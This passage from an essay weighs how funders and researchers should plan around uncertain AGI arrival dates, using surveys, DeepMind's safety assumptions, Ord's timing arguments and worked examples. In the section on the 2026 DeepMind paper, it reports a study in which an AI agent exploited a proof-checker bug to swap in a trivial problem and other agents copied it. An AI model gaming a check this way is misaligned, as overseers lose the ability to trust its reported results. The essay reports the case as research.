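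The author also points out that precaution alone doesn't help choose between projects. Anyone could use it to request $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching*, an ancient Chinese classic, might reduce the risk from AGI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Chappell's argument to support a particular grant. An applicant also has to explain why the proposed work would help with the kind of AGI that people are likely to build.

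The crop-disease fund can calculate when waiting would be worthwhile. Suppose that its directors pay for training for two years and will then know for certain whether AGI is going to arrive in time. If it is, they switch to collecting data, but because they start late they get only a share s of the gain B. If it isn't, they carry on with the training and lose nothing. Compared with paying for training throughout, waiting has an expected advantage of psB, while starting the data collection now has an expected advantage of pB − (1 − p)C. Waiting is therefore better when

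s > 1 − (1 − p)C / (pB)

If B is 20 and C is 1, the doubtful planner should wait if a late start would keep more than about 49% of the gain, and the confident planner only if it would keep more than about 98%. In practice, two years of evidence would leave some doubt, so waiting is worth less than this calculation suggests. In the bomb example, later research is so much more productive that s is far above 1, and waiting is right however likely the bomb is.

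Waiting for signs that AGI is near fails if the necessary research takes longer than the time left. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. A ten-year safety programme would have finished too late even if it had begun on the day of the discovery.

AI may give less warning than that, because AI systems can help with the research that produces better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people who are unusually good at predicting events of many kinds. If each advance speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years, according to the report.

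Others expect even less warning. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviews Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks that if nobody slows AI down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will come too late. If either is right, a funder who waits for conclusive evidence will have no time to use it.

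Research on how to pause AI development also has to start early, because governments that put it off until they need a pause won't be able to have one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole field down deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

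The comparison with the 1890s fits if AGI will need a completely new design. But if AGI develops from the systems that companies already sell, today's researchers are more like the physicists of 1939, who knew roughly what kind of bomb to worry about. The 1939 comparison now seems closer, which is a reason to start now on research that takes many years or uses evidence nobody can collect later, and to wait on research that better AI systems will soon make much easier.

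### Pascal's mugging

The threshold C/(B + C) approaches zero as B grows, so someone who claims a large enough benefit can make almost any plan look worthwhile. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom retold it in 2009 with Pascal as the victim. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him for it. Suppose the wallet contains 10 livres and Pascal sees only a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that the mugger is telling the truth. Handing it over still has a positive expected value if the promised reward is worth more than 10¹⁶ livres, and if Pascal becomes more doubtful, the mugger can compensate by promising more.

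Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning. Schwitzgebel suggests disregarding extremely improbable outcomes, which would block it, although any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Another reply is that larger promises are less believable, so Pascal's credence should fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

Chappell's argument is not Pascal's mugging, because 1% is not a tiny probability. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. There is also evidence that people may build superintelligence, whereas the mugger gives no evidence that he has magic powers. But the problem does arise if someone says that research on AGI deserves money however unlikely AGI is, because the future could contain 10⁵⁰ lives. The planner should then ask how much difference the research would make to those lives. For the crop-disease fund, B can't be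 larger than the harvests that the data would save.

Dismissing a risk by giving it a tiny probability can also be a mistake. In the discussion of Chappell's post, one participant guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million. Irving thinks there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of the development of AI smarter than people. Even if the two figures cover different periods, a five-million-fold gap suggests that at least one of them is reasoning very badly.

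Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why such low estimates are rarely trustworthy. An argument that an event has a tiny probability may itself contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is often much larger than the probability in its conclusion. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

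They applied this to the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, and it also applies to the guess about extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the guess is wrong and that, if it is wrong, the risk is 1%. The second term is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The original guess of 10⁻⁷ hardly affects the total, which is about a thousand times higher.

Someone who completely trusted the supposed proof by van Rooij and colleagues would have given almost no chance to AGI that learns from human behaviour, but Guerzhoy then found a serious gap in it. Very high estimates can also rest on flawed arguments, so a planner with an argument that AGI is 99.9% certain by 2036 should also ask how likely that argument is to be wrong.

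This reasoning does not make every strange possibility worth planning for, because it also matters how likely the event would be if the argument against it failed. Pascal's mugger would be extremely unlikely to have magic powers even if Pascal's reasons for distrusting him turned out to be bad. AGI, however, would be a realistic possibility if a particular argument against it failed, because many companies are trying to build it and it keeps getting closer.

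### What forecasters expect

AI Impacts carried out the latest large survey of AI researchers in 2023 (Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent in early 2026). The researchers' combined estimate was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that beat people at every task, by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the estimate had been a 50% chance by 2060.

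Researchers in the same survey gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. This sounds almost the same as high-level machine intelligence, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that the wording of a question can matter as much as what the researchers know. The researchers also had to assume that science would continue without disruption, so a planner who thinks a ban or a war is likely should lower the probabilities.

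A smaller panel answered a more precise question in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. If this happens at all, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 25% by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039.

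People who run AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) that Legg, another DeepMind founder, provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean, roughly, a system that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can.

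Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo on a podcast in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that society needs a sensible plan either way.

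| Forecaster | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply, without help | 50% by 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that a commercial system outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 20% by 2039 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
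| Legg, November 2026 | A system reaches "minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because each is about a different event. Someone could consistently accept Legg's 65% and both of Erdil's estimates by expecting a machine with ordinary human abilities very soon, an intelligence explosion probably not before 2029, and a long delay before machines take over the remaining jobs. A planner who averaged all the dates would get a number that doesn't describe any of these events.

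Another participant in the discussion of Chappell's post complained that nobody can refute such a forecast, since someone who gives AGI a 2% chance within ten years can claim to have been right whether or not it arrives. That is true of a single forecast, but a group's forecasts of nearer events can be scored. Benjamin Todd (2026) did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

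The expert panel's short-term forecasts show the same tendency. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, with more than seven months of the year left, an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. This is a reason to treat the panel's 20% as a low estimate, though it isn't proof, because AGI also depends on abilities that are harder to test.

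The panel's definition is also the closest to what the crop-disease fund needs, since a system that met it could do nearly all of a plant pathologist's desk work. A chance of a little under 20% by 2036 would be about twice the doubtful planner's 9%, and the panel's record suggests a higher figure. With a threshold of 4.8%, the directors should pay for the data collection whichever forecaster they trust. If they think the two mistakes are about equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and they have to decide whether to believe the panel or the people who run the laboratories.

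## How should AI research be divided when the arrival of AGI is uncertain?

The people who run the laboratories also have to plan around their own forecasts, and Google DeepMind has published the assumptions it plans on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the laboratory chooses its safety research. It plans for a system that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system would be more capable than the "minimal AGI" described by Legg, who is a co-author of the paper.

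For most risks, DeepMind's researchers think developers should release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then fix them. They reject this approach for anything that could seriously harm humanity as a whole, because waiting to see the harm would be too dangerous. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation. But people who work on a danger before it exists have little evidence to go on and may solve the wrong problem. As a compromise, DeepMind's researchers work now on dangers from abilities they can foresee, and leave others, including those specific to superintelligence, until they know more.

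### DeepMind's five assumptions

In their plan, Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep to the current paradigm, which they define broadly as learning and search, driven by more computing power, more data and better algorithms. A system that learns needs a signal of which actions are good. People will struggle to provide this signal once systems' actions become hard to judge, so DeepMind works on "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people assess what other AI systems do. These assessments will take a lot of resources and can cover only the situations that come up in training. DeepMind therefore also studies robust training, which means finding situations where a system is likely to fail and training it on them. A third line of work is monitoring, in which a system that takes little computing power to run checks everything and passes on only the most suspicious cases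 for a full assessment.

The evidence for this assumption is mostly past trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. About every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. An analysis that the plan relies on found no technical barrier to a 2030 training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

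DeepMind also assumes that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. The best chess program is rated 3643 and the best human player peaked at 2882, so the program should score 98.8% against that player. The DeepMind team has heard no convincing reason why other skills should be different. If the team is right, people will eventually be unable to supervise AI without help, and AI will have to do most of the intellectual work of safety research. This is a reason to study how people can check such research and to invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems.

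DeepMind's third assumption is that nobody knows when AGI will come, but it could plausibly be by 2030. Forecasters have a poor record. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A study of 95 predictions about AI found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from non-experts'. DeepMind therefore wants an "anytime" plan of safety measures that it could quickly add to its current way of building systems. The plan leaves out foundational research that might take many years, even though such research might make AI safer in the end.

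Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive does not by itself justify DeepMind's choice to leave out slow research, since it is equally a reason to begin research that would pay off if AGI comes late. A better reason is that a company trying to build AGI must always have some protection ready. Charities and governments are not in that position, so they can fund the slow research.

DeepMind also takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues use a simple economic model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it:

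(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the proportional rate of improvement. On the right, β is how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ is how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. More efficient software then does more research, so I = cA, and the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about an eighth less time than the one before if λ = 1.2, and about an eighth more if λ = 0.83.

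Economists have estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83 for chess programs, which would mean that progress slows down. Their central estimate for several other kinds of software is above 1, but they have too little data to rule out a value below 1. The model overstates growth because it leaves out the experiments that researchers have to run, and understates it because it holds the number of computers fixed. DeepMind considers rapid acceleration possible, which might leave people very little time to notice and deal with a new danger, so it wants AI to speed up safety research too.

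DeepMind's last assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that general ability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, even if all of these rise very fast. Researchers have predicted models' average scores on broad sets of tests to within 20 percentage points from models that used a tenth of the computing power. If progress is continuous, DeepMind can test and correct its safety methods on current systems and prepare for the next few increases in scale without protecting against every conceivable machine. Its plan can cope with sudden jumps if they are fairly small, rare and limited to particular skills.

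Shah and colleagues consider two ways their assumption about the paradigm could be wrong. If progress became very slow before AI was capable of severe harm, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the plan would "fail relatively gracefully" because there would be less to protect people from. If developers moved to a new paradigm, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and DeepMind would have to rethink its whole approach.

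The word "gracefully" refers only to the danger to the public, not to the opportunity cost, since the money and the researchers' time would still be gone. But a new paradigm would be worse, because AGI could then arrive when most safety research was about a different kind of machine. Other funders therefore have a reason to support some research that does not depend on how AGI works.

### What DeepMind's 2026 paper changes

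*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), by another DeepMind team that also included Legg, considers what might happen after AGI. It uses a less demanding definition of AGI: a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem. The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow at the same time: larger systems, a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating AGIs, and AI that improves AI.

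Genewein and colleagues rely less on the current paradigm than the 2025 plan does. They report a fairly broad consensus that training a large model on human data and then fine-tuning it will not be enough for AGI. Researchers are looking for the missing ingredients, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Part of this difference is a matter of definition, because the 2025 plan defined the paradigm broadly enough to include many such additions. But Genewein and colleagues also treat a completely new paradigm as something to prepare for, and they call for theory that would apply to superintelligence however it is built.

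They still find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, but they discuss one possible limit at length. A system that learns from human writing may be confined to concepts people have already invented. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work out general relativity. Hassabis has proposed a similar test. If this "abstraction barrier" exists, it might keep each system at about human level, though millions of copies working together could still achieve far more than people.

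Their figures also make a stall look less harmless. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in ten years. In 2026 OpenAI used AI to find nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Even if AI never became more capable, almost anyone might eventually be able to afford such a search. A stall would make research on superintelligence less urgent, but people would still need research on cyberattacks and AI's effect on jobs.

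One estimate of how much AI could accelerate research combines three trends: each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, rounded down to 10. Keeping computer chips improving at the same rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI systems could do that research, tenfold yearly growth would supply an 18-fold increase in research effort in a little over a year. The AI systems would still have to wait for experiments, as people do.

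The 2025 plan depends on AI systems that help oversee others, and Genewein and colleagues describe a study that gives this idea some support. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents then objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers think the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or reach a human. Laboratories can now design procedures for punishing cheats and alerting humans, using existing systems.

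The 2026 paper also assumes that people will make AI safe enough for progress to continue, though it says this is "by no means a given". It accepts this claim in Cohen's sense, as a premise that lets it concentrate on the technology. Its list of open questions therefore gives more room to forecasting, testing and groups of AI systems than to safety, so the list is a poor guide to how much a funder should spend on each. The paper does call for research on how governments could slow AI down in practice, and it advises planners to prepare for varied scenarios and keep revising how plausible each one is.

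### Work for early, middle and late arrival

The best time to do research depends on the kind of research. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may discover that it was the wrong kind, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

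Ord also describes work that is worth more if people do it early. The sooner someone finds out that a field is going in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. A person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Recruits bring in more recruits, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to go through a series of stages, each finished before the next can start, so hiring more people later can't fully make up for a late start. He was least certain about this last point.

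When he wrote this, the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. He recommended spending the next ten years mainly on finding the right direction, training and recruiting, and leaving most specific research until afterwards. This was good advice, since nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Those ten years are over, and researchers can now experiment on systems that may develop into AGI, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait.

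Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that planners should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after he wrote.

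Planning only for the most likely arrival period would be a mistake, even for someone who expects AI to advance quickly. Kokotajlo forecasts a 28% chance that AI matching top experts will arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A plan made only for the next term would therefore have a 65% chance of targeting the wrong period.

An early arrival would also happen in a world much like today's. If transformative AI came in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as now. By 2035, Ord suggests, the leading companies might have gone bankrupt, China might lead in chips, and unemployment might have made voters much more willing to regulate AI. Work intended for later dates should therefore depend less on the present holders of power. Together with DeepMind's plan, his two essays suggest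 roughly this division:

| Arrival | Suitable work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Within about 5 years | Monitoring, safety measures for current systems, emergency plans | It can be ready in time and can rely on today's companies and laws |
| In about 5–15 years | Doctorates, books, new organisations, foundational research | People have time to finish it and use the results |
| Later | New research fields, theory that applies to any kind of AI | Small beginnings can grow, and the details of today's systems will have stopped mattering |

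Slow work can produce results sooner than its founders expect. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and Dafoe helped write both of the DeepMind papers.

Ord also used to think it was too late to write another book about the risks of AI, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now reasons that there is only about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI.

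### Favouring the dates when work matters most

There is a good case for giving the early arrival of AGI more attention than its probability alone would justify. People are least prepared for it, and each AI safety researcher makes more difference now because there are probably fewer of them than there will be later. If AGI comes late, later researchers can do much of the work that today's researchers leave undone. Ord supports this kind of hedging and thinks governments and universities do far too little of it.

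Suppose a foundation has £100 million for AI safety, and its directors use Ord's probabilities for transformative AI. They guess that the same amount of successful work would matter four times as much if transformative AI arrives by 2031, and twice as much if it arrives between 2031 and 2038, as it would if it arrives later, so they give the three periods weights of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose also that each doubling of the money spent on preparing for a period adds the same amount of successful work. The value of the last pound spent on a period is then proportional to the period's probability times its weight, divided by the amount already spent on it. The foundation does best when this value is equal for all three periods, which means dividing the money in proportion to probability times weight.

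| Arrival | Probability | Weight | Probability × weight | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 42% |
| 2031–2038 | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 32% |
| After 2038 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 26% |

The weights double the share for early arrival, but more than half of the money still goes to preparing for later dates. Splitting the money this way makes sense only if returns diminish. If the hundredth grant for early arrival did as much good as the first, the foundation should spend everything on early arrival, because 0.8 is the largest product. In practice, additional grants tend to do less good because funders run out of good projects and people.

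A community of researchers can divide its effort among several kinds of work, but each researcher has to choose one. A student, for example, can't complete 26% of a doctorate. When choosing, researchers should consider what everybody else is already doing as well as when AGI is likely to arrive.

The weights are risky to rely on because they are guesses that nobody can check, and they can easily affect the division more than the probabilities do. If the directors had given early arrival a weight of 40 instead of 4, its share would be 88%, and only about £5.5 million would be left for the period after 2038, even though that period has half of the total probability. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival, though he can't be sure without seeing everything they do. Such a bet can also do harm if it fails, because people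 who keep announcing that AGI is about to arrive may be ignored in 2035, when their advice could be most useful.

### Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AGI is a bad guiding goal for the field, so they would not start from an arrival date. They name six traps that this goal makes worse. Two of them, the "illusion of consensus" and "supercharging bad science", come from the vagueness of the word. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the definition of intelligence as purely technical, when it depends on which abilities people value. "Generality debt" means relying on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving other disciplines and communities out of the choice of goals.

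The remaining trap, the "goal lottery", is the most important for a funder. A field may adopt a goal because of luck or financial incentives, without good scientific or social reasons. Deep learning, for example, revived in the 2010s partly because chips that were good at doing many calculations at once were available.

DeepMind's case for its first assumption shows how such a lottery can continue. DeepMind expects the current paradigm to last partly because companies have already committed so much money and so many trained people to it that rival approaches will struggle to attract either. This is good evidence about what companies will do. It is also a reason for public funders not to make the same assumption in everything they support, because doing so would help keep money and people away from the alternatives.

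Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue a variety of approaches and include a wider range of people in choosing the goals. Much of DeepMind's safety research already has specific goals, since researchers can test whether a monitoring system catches a cheating agent. But DeepMind's plan defines AGI by "a wide range" of tasks without listing them, which is a fair example of generality debt.

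Many AI researchers also seem to prioritize other goals over AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report by 24 experienced researchers. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to a summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Given a choice, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits first, and 23% put the direct pursuit of AGI first. The 77% do not necessarily oppose AGI, because a person can want both and still have to say which matters more.

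In the survey, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, but this also conflicts less with DeepMind's position than it seems to. DeepMind's paradigm includes new algorithms as well as more computing power, and its 2026 paper also expresses doubt about scaling alone. The 76% may represent fewer people than the headlines suggested. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions about AGI, the figure is based on about 150 people, who probably cared about the subject more than most.

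Doubts about AGI can lead to a one-sided plan too. In 1973 the British Science Research Council published a survey of AI commissioned from the mathematician James Lighthill. He saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but very little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. He argued that the number of possibilities a general-purpose program has to search grows explosively as problems get larger. British funders then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983.

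Lighthill was right that general-purpose machines were nowhere near, but it was a mistake to keep so little research going in case they became possible later. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, struggled to get funding in Britain in the late 1970s and moved to the United States, though the Lighthill report may not have been the only reason. According to AAAI, AI researchers also learned from the field's repeated "winters" to avoid speculating about the future, and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. As a result, they did little of the planning that laboratories are now rushing to do.

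### Plans that work whether or not AGI comes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would reject the foundation's table altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI is likely to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people remaining in control. They also argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability for an AI catastrophe. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and poker players have an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI risk have neither past cases nor an exact model, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and the policy may make matters worse.

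They think compromise between the two views often fails because a defence against one danger can increase another. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in those companies. They therefore look for policies that are useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

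Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for research funding, where they think compromise is healthy. They want more money for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use it, which they say researchers know strikingly little about. They also recommend joint projects between researchers who disagree. Kapoor took part in a similar effort with the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), the two sides still disagreed about the long run but agreed on a good deal of policy for the next few years.

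Their criticism of probabilities is a good reason to distrust the exact shares in the foundation's table, since one guess was enough to move early arrival from 42% to 88%. But the directors still have to divide the £100 million, and any division implies a view about which dates and dangers matter most, even if nobody writes it down. A policy with "no regret" also has an opportunity cost, because money spent on incident reports can't be spent on training researchers.

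Their approach works best as a first step. The foundation could start by funding projects that would be useful whenever AGI arrives and under either view, such as incident reporting, studies of misuse and better monitoring of current systems. It would then need its guesses about dates only to divide the remaining money among projects that compete directly.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligence harder to control. One is to encourage companies to release powerful models openly, so that many people can study them and use them for defence. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from how they expect. A funder can change course by declining to renew a grant, but nobody can reverse an open release once thousands of people have copied the model.

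## Should researchers in other fields plan around AGI?

A foundation can divide £100 million among projects that suit different AGI arrival dates, but a soil scientist or a historian usually has to choose one project and spend years on it. If AI will soon do that project in a fraction of the time, starting it now may waste effort. People applied this argument for waiting to spaceships and computers before they applied it to AGI.

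### Kennedy's wait calculation

In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), Andrew Kennedy describes an "incentive trap" in which travellers to another star may put off leaving because they expect a faster ship, built later, to overtake them. If every generation reasons this way, nobody ever leaves. Kennedy showed that if technology grows steadily, there is a best time to leave.

Kennedy's example is a journey to Barnard's Star, six light years away. A ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second would take about 12,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. If the speed people can reach doubles every hundred years, those who wait 690 years can make the journey in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. Those who leave after about 635 years would travel for 145 and arrive slightly sooner, after 780. *The Incentive Trap* (Futility Closet, 2020) quotes this answer from Kennedy.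 It is the best time to leave because each further year of waiting shortens the journey by less than a year. People who waited 800 years would travel for about 47, but they would arrive 67 years after those who left at the best time.

Five astronomers at the University of Arizona applied the same reasoning to research in 1999, half as a joke. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computers, and the researcher waits s months before buying one, it finishes after

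s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

If computers double in speed every 18 months, waiting to buy one saves time only when the calculation would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months on a current machine. For a calculation that would take 41 months, a researcher would finish about three months sooner by waiting a year, then buying a new computer and running it for 26 months.

Both calculations rely on steady growth. *Simulations* (2012) cautions that Moore's law, the trend the astronomers used, is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Kennedy thought travellers should not delay in the hope of a breakthrough that past growth gives no reason to expect. Researchers who wait for AGI are also waiting for a large change on an unknown date, but they have much better evidence for it than Kennedy's travellers would have for a new kind of engine.

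### A six-year project

Suppose a soil scientist is considering a project that would take six years without AI. From some unknown date, an AI system will be able to do all of it in one year, or half of it in six months. The scientist could start now and hand over whatever remains when the AI arrives. Or the scientist could do other work until the AI arrives, and start the project without it if it hasn't come after five years.

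| When AI can do the project | Results if the scientist starts now | Results if the scientist postpones | Extra work from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | After 2 years 8 months | After 3 years | 2 years |
| After 5 years | After 5 years 2 months | After 6 years | 5 years |
| Not for at least 11 years | After 6 years | After 11 years | None |

Unlike Kennedy's travellers, who can't change ships halfway, the scientist can change methods, so starting now never delays the result. At worst, the AI has to start from scratch and finishes when it would have anyway. The scientist may still waste a lot of work. If the AI arrives after five years, those five years of work will have brought the result forward by only ten months.

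If the three rows have chances of 25%, 25% and 50%, starting now brings the result forward by an average of 2.8 years and takes an average of 1.75 years of extra work. About 90% of that gain comes from the last row, so starting now mainly protects against AI arriving late. A scientist who gives the rows chances of 50%, 40% and 10% would gain only one year for three years of extra work. They should probably postpone the project, unless the result is urgent or they have nothing else worth doing.

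### Experiments that AI can't hurry

Many projects would not shrink from six years to one. Suppose the soil scientist needs four years to grow crops on test plots and two to analyse the results, and AI speeds up only the analysis, by a factor of ten. With AI, the project takes 4.2 years. If the AI arrives in three years, a scientist who plants now will have results in 4.2 years, and one who waits for the AI will have them in 7.2.

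Scientists already report something like this. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 of them for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall adds that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The scientists estimated these savings themselves and came from online panels that may include too many frequent AI users.

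Hall attributes the difference between fields to how researchers check their results. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check what it does. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that machines can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

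AI companies' own studies reach similar conclusions. Anthropic's economists and their colleagues analysed 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports their estimate that AI could raise scientific output by up to 16 times, but that current technology raises it by about two times, and only in computational fields. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

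If AI makes hypotheses plentiful and experiments remain slow, good experimental data will become more valuable. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that the most urgent question for science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas, and that AI agents will need datasets prepared for them. Google sells such agents, but the survey suggests the concern is real. This also supports the crop-disease fund's plan to collect samples and records, because even an AGI that needed fewer experiments could not sample past outbreaks.

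### What to leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a sweeping version of the case for postponing, in which people need only make superintelligence safe and can then leave every other problem to it. They accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand will make a difference only until that AI arrives.

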